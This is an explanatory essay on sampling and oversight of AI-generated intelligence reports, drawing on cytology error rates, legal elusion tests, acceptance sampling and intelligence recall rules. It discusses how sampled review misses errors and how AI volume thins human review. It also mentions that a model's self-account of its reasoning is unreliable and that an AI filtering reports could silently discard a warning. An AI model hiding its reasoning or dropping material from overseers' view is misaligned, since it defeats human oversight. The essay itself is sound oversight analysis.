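A laboratory can report the abnormal smears it missed as a share of the smears it called negative or as a share of all its abnormal smears, and the two figures can be very different. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review from the 1990s, lists a state laboratory where 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears turned out to be abnormal. The same laboratory had missed between 9% and 12% of its abnormal smears. The first figure is small mainly because most women's smears are normal. According to the CDC, some published studies had reported the first kind of figure under the name of the second.

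In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have millions to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those decisions to sort the rest. The lawyers may never read most of the documents the software classes as irrelevant, but they can read a random sample of them to look for relevant ones it missed. This check is called an elusion test.

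The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, so it is the same thing as sensitivity. If the review found *F* relevant documents and discarded *D* documents, of which a share *e* are relevant, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{F}{F+eD}$$

Suppose a company reviews a million documents, finds 2,000 relevant ones and discards the other 998,000. Lawyers read 2,000 of the discarded documents and find that ten are relevant. The elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is therefore about 0.5%. That implies about 4,990 relevant documents were discarded, so the review found only 2,000 of about 6,990, a recall of 29%. The company might still present the low elusion rate as proof of a thorough search, but the rate would have been only 0.7% if it had discarded all million documents without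 looking.

The estimate of recall is also imprecise. Ten relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 give a 95% interval for elusion of 0.24% to 0.92%, so recall could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. Even if the lawyers had found no relevant documents in the sample, the discarded pile could still have held nearly 1,500 by the rule of three, and recall could have been as low as 57%.

An intelligence agency could mislead itself in the same way. In the earlier example, the AI screener flags only one of the month's ten serious failures, so its recall for serious failures is 10%, yet about 0.01% of the unflagged reports contain one.

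### The Broiler Chicken protocol

*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) sets out in detail how to test such a review. It is an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois on how the parties should search their files. Buyers of chicken meat allege in the case that producers conspired to raise prices, according to a later opinion, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2024).

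Once a party thinks it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it draws a sample of 3,000. If it used software, the sample contains 500 documents that the review marked as relevant, 500 that people read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software set aside unread. The party mixes them together, and a lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 without any sign of which group each came from.

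With invented results, the calculation might look like this:

| Pile | Documents in pile | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by people | 150,000 | 500 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Set aside by software | 800,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,000 |

The review found 45,000 of an estimated 56,000 relevant documents, so recall is about 80%. The second pile is sampled because people reject relevant documents too. A party that used no software still has to test its lawyers' work by sampling 2,500 documents from the pile they rejected.

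Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider what the missed documents contain. A review may therefore be adequate with lower recall or inadequate with higher recall. Missing a duplicate of an email the other side already has matters little, but missing even one document that reveals something new may matter a great deal.

The other side receives a list of all 3,000 documents with the lawyer's decision on each, and copies of any relevant ones the review had missed, unless they are privileged. If too many important documents remain, the search continues and the party may have to repeat the test. A court-appointed expert, called a special master, settles disagreements. The order set these steps in advance, so it doesn't show how well any party's review did.

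An agency could copy most of the procedure. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 92,450 reports that the screener passed and find seven with false citations. If the agency also knows that the screener correctly flagged 2,700 reports, it could estimate the screener's sensitivity at roughly 80% to 95%. Reading the sample would take 2,000 hours, twice what the agency's reviewers have in a month.

Two of the protocol's strengths would be harder for an agency to copy. First, in a lawsuit the opposing side examines the results and has every reason to find fault, while an agency normally checks its own work. Second, a document the software wrongly set aside stays in the company's files, where lawyers can still retrieve it if the test goes badly. By the time an agency tests the reports its screener passed, commanders may have acted on them, unless the agency held back the whole batch.

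### What happened when AI doubled the code

Software companies have recently faced something close to the agency's problem, because AI tools can write code faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it is merged into the product.

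The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the changes got larger. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest was also due to AI. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but by these figures the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

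The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the data don't show how long anyone looked. Still, an agency that tracked only how many reports its reviewers approved would not notice if they stopped opening the sources.

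This was not sampled review in the strict sense, because the company didn't choose at random which changes people would read. It also never established an error rate for the changes people skipped. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and monitor the code people no longer read.

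### Why few reversals do not mean few errors

The most encouraging result is that the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one declined slightly. It would probably have risen if weaker review had let much more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

That is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a fault shows up as a reversion only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. A security hole that no attacker has found would not count, nor would code that works today but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues add that the AI label may favour safer changes, and that rapid growth in pull requests lowers the share that are reversions. Reversions per developer did rise, about 1.4-fold.

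The study also can't isolate the effect of reduced human review. AI review spread across the company at about the same time as the new target, and better AI models soon followed. If those models wrote better code, the improvement could have hidden some of the damage from weaker review.

Other data from 2026 suggest the opposite. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) summarises a report by Faros AI, another vendor, on 22,000 developers at many stages of adopting AI tools.

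Incidents per pull request rose by 243%, bugs per developer by 54%, and merges without any review by 31.3%. Both companies are vendors, and missing reviews may not have caused the rise in incidents. But incidents and reversions measure different things, so both sets of figures could be right.

### When a missed error comes to light

The smear studies have an advantage over reversions, because a missed abnormality may later show up as a diagnosis. US regulations require laboratories to use this information. When a patient's current smear shows a high-grade lesion, the laboratory must reread any negative smears it still holds from her previous five years. It must also compare its most serious smear findings with tissue samples, where available.

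Such look-backs find far more errors per slide than random rereading, which gives the laboratory more mistakes to learn from. At the state laboratory in the CDC's review, 0.7% of randomly chosen negatives were wrong, compared with 13.6% of those from the five years before a diagnosis of a high-grade lesion or cancer. The second figure comes only from women who turned out to be ill, so it isn't an error rate for the laboratory.

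Knowing the outcome can bias someone who rereads a slide. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, guarded against this in an audit of Poland's screening programme. They matched screening records with the national cancer registry to find negative slides from women who developed cervical cancer within 42 months. They mixed in two other slides for each one, and three experienced pathologists judged the whole set independently.

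A cervical cancer diagnosis after a negative smear doesn't prove that someone misread the slide. In a Spanish study, *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, reviewers who reread negative smears taken before a cancer diagnosis judged 27.1% of them to be false negatives. For some of the others, the abnormal cells may never have reached the slide, or the cancer may have developed unusually fast. Similarly, an error in an intelligence report doesn't prove to a reviewer that the AI system misread its sources, because the decisive document may never have reached it.

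Laboratories also use a patient's history to choose which smears to reread. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports that 78.5% of 492 laboratories treated a negative smear as high-risk if the patient had an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year, and 67.3% did so after an abnormal biopsy. Intelligence agencies rarely have such firm evidence for judging which reports are risky.

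Software reviewers often get faster feedback, since a serious fault may crash a program within hours of its release. Legal reviewers get less, because a relevant document that nobody produced can stay in the company's files indefinitely unless another party reveals a copy. This makes the blind sample especially valuable in legal review.

How easily reviewers can confirm an error varies more in intelligence than in any of these fields. A false citation is as easy to confirm as a software fault if someone opens the source. Reviewers can check in June whether a forecast that a government will fall by then was right, but they may never learn whether a judgment about what a foreign leader privately intends was correct.

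Feedback also depends on the direction of the error. Officials discovered that the report about the Chinese ship was false because they looked at the intelligence again before boarding. If an AI system had made the opposite mistake and described a cargo of weapons parts as ordinary freight, officials would have had no operation to prepare and probably no reason to look again.

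## What should an agency do when a sample turns up errors?

Suppose reviewers find false citations in 30 of the month's 1,000 sampled reports and correct all 30. At the same error rate, about 2,970 of the 99,000 unread reports still contain false citations. Sampling improves those reports only if the agency acts on what it learns, for example by holding back a batch, recalling released reports or repairing the AI system that wrote them.

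### Releasing or rejecting a whole batch

Factories faced this decision long before AI. In the 1920s, engineers at the Bell telephone companies wanted to keep bad parts out of their equipment without inspecting every part. Dodge and Romig used probability theory to work out how to do this with as little inspection as possible (*A Method of Sampling Inspection*, 1929), then published ready-made plans (*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, 1941).

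The method is acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch and counts the faulty items. If the count is no higher than a limit, called the acceptance number, the batch goes out. If it is higher, people inspect the rest of the batch. Either way, they correct or replace every faulty item they find. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military used the method on bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Reading a report doesn't destroy it, so an agency could check every report if it had the time.

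Suppose the agency divides each month's output into five batches of 20,000. It reads 200 reports from each batch and releases the batch if at most two are faulty, which uses up all 1,000 readings. If the batch's true error rate is *p*, the chance of release is very nearly

$$P_a=\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{200}{k}p^k(1-p)^{200-k}$$

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots this chance against *p*, and the table gives some points on it. The last two columns assume that people read every rejected batch in full and correct all its errors.

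| True error rate | Chance of release | Average readings per batch | Average error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 220 | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 1,800 | 0.46% |
| 1% | 68% | 6,600 | 0.67% |
| 2% | 24% | 15,300 | 0.47% |
| 3% | 6% | 18,800 | 0.18% |

As the error rate before review increases, the error rate after review rises at first and then falls because people read most of the bad batches in full. Its maximum, which Dodge and Romig call the average outgoing quality limit, is about 0.68% for this plan.

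That guarantee would take more reviewers than the agency has. At the agency's usual error rate of 3%, the plan would take about 94,000 readings a month and 630 reviewers, hardly fewer than the 670 needed to read everything. Even at 0.5%, the occasional rejected batch would raise the average to 8,900 readings a month, or 59 reviewers.

Releasing a batch after finding two errors in its sample can be reasonable, because insisting on a clean sample can waste a lot of work. Dodge and Romig compared plans for batches of 1,000 that would each let through only a tenth of batches with 3% faulty items. The first plan sampled 75 items and allowed no faults, while the second sampled 170 and allowed two. When the usual fault rate was 0.45%, the first plan rejected 29% of batches and the second only 4%. Including the full inspection of rejected batches, inspectors checked an average of 340 items per batch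 under the first plan and 205 under the second. Taking a second sample when the first is borderline generally reduces the number of items checked by at least another tenth.

### Where the method breaks down

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never miss an error. If the agency's reviewers notice only 60% of false citations, a batch with a 3% error rate has a 30% chance of release instead of 6%. Reviewers may also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged 5% of sound reports, they would flag about ten in every 200, and nearly every batch would fail unless somebody confirmed the flags before counting them.

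The method also helps little if all batches are equally bad. In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood showed that if every item has the same independent chance of a fault, the number of faults in a sample provides no information about the number in the rest of the batch. Brown and Rutemiller (1974) similarly point out in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* that when a factory's error rate is constant, accepted and rejected batches have the same underlying quality. The agency should therefore group reports that share a model version or a prompt, so that a bad prompt produces a recognisably bad batch.

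Acceptance sampling is poorly suited to serious failures. If a batch of 20,000 contains two, a sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including either. Dodge and Romig excluded characteristics of "vital importance" from sampling when it was feasible to inspect every item.

### Getting stricter after repeated failures

The US military built a more flexible system on the same idea. Under MIL-STD-105D, published by the Defense Department in 1963, a purchaser sets an acceptable quality level, an error rate at which most batches should pass. According to Brown and Rutemiller, the purchaser must switch to tightened inspection, which usually allows fewer errors in the sample, after rejecting two of the last five batches. The purchaser can return to normal inspection after accepting five batches in a row. If ten batches in a row stay under tightened inspection, sampling has to stop. The producer might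 then halt production to make adjustments, and the purchaser might require full inspection of the next few batches.

Brown and Rutemiller calculated how many batches a producer would submit, on average, before the rules stopped sampling. With an acceptable level of 1% and a usual sample of 125, the average was about 1,300 batches if the producer's true rate was 1%, 23 if it was 2%, and 14 if it was 3%. For an agency with five batches a month, sampling would stop on average after about 22 years at 1%, nearly five months at 2%, and nearly three months at 3%.

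The Defense Department cancelled its standard in 1995 in favour of civilian ones, including one that John D. Cook describes as remarkably similar to it. An agency could borrow the stopping rule even if it can't read rejected batches in full. If an AI system's batches failed repeatedly, the agency would stop releasing that system's reports until somebody had found the cause.

### Deming's case for all or nothing

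W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, argued in *Out of the Crisis* that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his rule. Let $k_1$ be the cost of inspecting one item and $k_2$ the cost of putting things right if a faulty item gets through. Inspecting an item costs $k_1$, while letting it through unchecked costs $p\,k_2$ on average. It is therefore cheaper to inspect everything if

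$$p>\frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

and to inspect nothing if *p* is lower. Inspecting only some of the items mixes the cheaper policy with the dearer one.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit, and a faulty circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would break even if 1% of circuits were faulty, but only 0.015% were. With 60 circuits in each television, the company was wasting nearly $18 per set. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost 25 cents, and correcting an error later cost $500. Checking would break even at an error rate of 0.05%, and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

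Suppose the invented agency spends $100 to read a report. If a false citation costs $1,000 to correct later, the break-even rate is 10%, so at a rate of 3% the agency should leave the reports unread. Serious failures occur in one report in 10,000, so reading every report to catch them is worthwhile if the average failure costs more than $1 million. If reviewers recognise only 60% of serious failures, the threshold rises to about $1.7 million. Boarding a foreign ship by mistake could easily cost more than that.

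But Deming's assumptions don't fit intelligence well. He assumed that the company tests every finished product, and that a faulty part always makes the product fail the test. Missing a faulty circuit costs only $30 because the company finds it before the television ships. An agency has no such final test, so a missed error can lead to a war. He also assumed a stable error rate, and an agency can't measure its rate of serious failures well enough to compare it with any threshold.

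The rule is more useful when applied to separate groups of reports. It suggests reading every report where the stakes are very high and almost none where they are low, instead of spreading readings thinly over both. SPC for Excel stresses that even under "no inspection", a company must still inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. The agency's random baseline serves this purpose.

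### What delay costs

Holding reports until a batch passes would delay warnings. A batch of 20,000 takes six days to accumulate, and seven reviewers need about four working days to read 200 reports. A warning from the first day could be ten days old when it goes out. If a batch with a 3% error rate fails, the agency holds back about 19,400 sound reports along with the 600 faulty ones.

Smaller batches would help, but each would need nearly as large a sample as a bigger batch. With batches of 2,000 reports, which take about 14 hours to write, the agency would have to read roughly 10,000 a month instead of 1,000.

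An agency could handle urgent reports separately. The Department of Homeland Security's instruction *Office of Intelligence and Analysis Production of Finished Intelligence* (2022) allows a senior official to change the review process in a crisis. If there isn't time to finish the usual checks, the intelligence office releases the product and sends a copy to the department's legal, privacy and civil liberties offices. In less urgent cases, if the heads of those offices object and the dispute isn't resolved, the product stays inside the department until the deputy secretary settles it.

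The fast route is risky because a false alarm also looks urgent. An AI-written claim that a ship is carrying nuclear components would almost certainly take it, so a person should read each report on that route before release, even if only for a few minutes.

### Recalling reports after release

If a faulty report has already gone out, the agency has to revise or recall it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) sets the rules for US agencies. A substantive revision corrects a significant error, such as an inaccurate paragraph, in a report that is still valid. A substantive recall withdraws a report because of serious doubts about its accuracy, its source or its judgments. Administrative notices cover matters such as spelling mistakes or wrong classification, and a separate type of recall covers compliance with surveillance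 law.

The agency must notify everyone who received the original, explain the reason and tell them what to do. It must also be able to find its own products that repeat or rely on a recalled one, and warn their readers. ODNI's *Revision Recall* provides a machine-readable format for the notices, which would let software pass them on.

These rules were a response to the continued use of discredited intelligence. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological laboratories was a fabricator. His claims still appeared in that October's national estimate on Iraq and in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February. The presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence reported this in March 2005, and ODNI issued its first recall rules that August.

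AI could make recall much harder because it produces so many reports that draw on one another. If three later reports use a faulty one, and three more use each of those, then after four rounds 120 other reports may need correction. ODNI requires a separate notice for each revised or recalled product. If the invented agency somehow found all 3,000 of a month's false citations, its readers would receive 3,000 notices and might soon stop opening them.

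A notice also can't undo a decision. If the military had boarded the Chinese ship, recalling the report the next day would have corrected the files without undoing the boarding or its consequences.

People may disagree about whether a report should be recalled. In February 2026, the CIA retracted or revised 19 products. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile argued that one of them, on women's role in white supremacist violence, was sound and that the decision reflected the administration's politics. Senator Mark Warner also objected, saying in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that intelligence professionals should make such judgments. An agency will find it easier to defend a recall over a false citation, because anyone with access can check the source.

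New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias*, citing *The Washington Post*, says the CIA would remove the recalled reports from its databases. Deleting them stops further use, but unless the agency keeps a restricted copy, reviewers may struggle to work out which later reports relied on the deleted text.

### Finding the related reports

To trace an error, reviewers need to know which model version wrote each report, which prompt it followed and which documents it received. If the publishing software recorded every document the AI system opened, a search could list all 20 reports containing errors from one of the forgeries described earlier. One reviewer could read those 20 in half a week, whereas a new random sample of 1,000 reports would probably include none of them.

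The cause of an error isn't always obvious. If a report confuses two ministers with the same surname, the fault could lie in a source, the prompt or the model. To narrow it down, reviewers could read the other reports that share its sources, then a random sample of those that share only its prompt, and then some that share only its model version. If the fault affects at least a tenth of the 2,000 reports from one prompt, a random sample of 29 has at least a 95% chance of including another case. If it does include one, the agency could hold that prompt's reports and keep releasing the rest.

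Records have to come from the software. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a 2026 article by people who build intelligence programs, warns that a model's account of its reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. A log of opened documents may include many that had no effect on the report. That gives reviewers some extra reading, but it is safer than missing a report that depended on the forgery.

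ODNI has begun to standardise how public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, are cited, under new rules that Federal News Network reported in December 2024. A citation shows where a claim came from, but to find a faulty prompt the agency would also need records that don't appear in the finished text.

### Writing fewer reports

An agency could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing only as many reports as its people can read. At 1,000 reports a month, seven reviewers could read every report once, and 20 could give each one three levels of review.

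The best argument for this is that customers have limited time too. If each of the 100,000 reports took ten minutes to read, reading them all would be a full-time job for 111 officials. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion article, argues that agencies can collect information but can't "prioritize, interpret, and act on" it in time. The article is about attention in general, but it suggests that many of the 99,000 extra reports would add little. A hurried official could still mistake any of them for checked analysis.

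A cap on the number of reports would do more harm than good if many readers each needed a few reports of their own. *After the Intelligence Cycle* gives the example of a Nordic manufacturer that depends on the Strait of Hormuz and a Latin American farming company that doesn't. They need different assessments of the same crisis, and AI makes it affordable to write both. Under a cap, somebody must also decide which 1,000 reports to write or keep. If an AI system decides, it could discard a draft that contains a warning, and no reviewer would see it.

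### Reading only the reports that could prompt action

The agency could keep its high output but require reviewers to read in full any report that might lead to a strike, an arrest or a change of policy. If there were 800 such reports a month, reviewers could read all of them and still have 200 readings left for a random baseline. This follows Deming's logic by concentrating reading where errors do the most harm.

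DHS provides a partial precedent, because it gives sensitive products an extra check but still reviews the rest. Its intelligence office requires formal clearance from lawyers and from privacy and civil liberties staff only for products that meet certain criteria, such as naming an individual or describing the activities of children. Those staff still receive the other products and can object to them. Every finished product also goes through at least two reviewers and a final approval.

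Officials may also act on reports that nobody expected to matter. The agency could label unread reports and ask officials to request a reading before they act on one. A commander planning to board a ship can usually spare an hour for that. But this wouldn't catch a report that misses a danger, such as one that wrongly calls a cargo harmless.

### Approving the process instead of each product

Some writers expect people to stop checking individual outputs and instead oversee the system that produces them. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, describes three phases. In the first, officers oversee AI systems and verify their outputs. By the last, officers concentrate on oversight, strategy and final decisions, and teams of people and AI systems can act within their missions without referring each decision to superiors. Schlickenmaier's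 *Software-Defined Intelligence* also calls for changes to process and policy, and warns that agencies could otherwise become obsolete without noticing.

Fixing the process can do more good than correcting individual reports. If one badly written prompt causes 600 of the month's 3,000 false citations, rewriting it could lower the error rate from 3% to 2.4%. Correcting only the 30 faulty reports in the sample would barely change it. Dodge and Romig thought that finding the causes of defects was the most efficient way to control quality in factories, and that the expense of inspecting rejected batches gave manufacturers a strong reason to do it. The team that runs an agency's AI system would have the same reason only if it bore some of the expense when a batch failed.

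But people can't oversee a process without evidence about its products. Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI, and they don't propose an error rate at which people should step in. CIA director Ratcliffe wants the agency to take "smart risks" and "course correct", and he said "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). An agency can correct course only after it notices an error. A monthly random sample and a stopping rule could alert it to common errors, but might alert it to serious failures years too late.

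### Letting readers question the record

*After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable record of the analysis, including the sources, the weight analysts gave them, the alternatives they considered and the judgments they reached. Readers could question it through a chat system instead of waiting for the next report. If a judgment proved wrong, analysts could trace the mistake to the weight they gave a particular source. They would also keep each judgment in its original form so they could score it honestly once the outcome was known.

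This is an attractive answer to hidden assumptions, because a reader could see what an assessment took for granted. But the article bases the record on human judgments and uses AI mainly to collect, organise and present information. By the article's own account, the design doesn't make analysts more accurate by itself and has no long track record yet. The invented agency's AI systems also make the judgments, so its record would show what they read and wrote but wouldn't reliably show why they reached a conclusion.

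Most policymakers also have little time to inspect such a record. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, another article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as a job that decision-makers delegate because they can't observe and interpret the world for themselves. Asking them to audit the analysis would give part of that job back to them.

The chat system would also create more unread text. If 1,000 officials each asked five questions a day, it would write about 150,000 answers a month, and the agency would have to sample those. The record might be most useful to the agency's own reviewers, who need it to trace linked errors whether or not any policymaker opens it.
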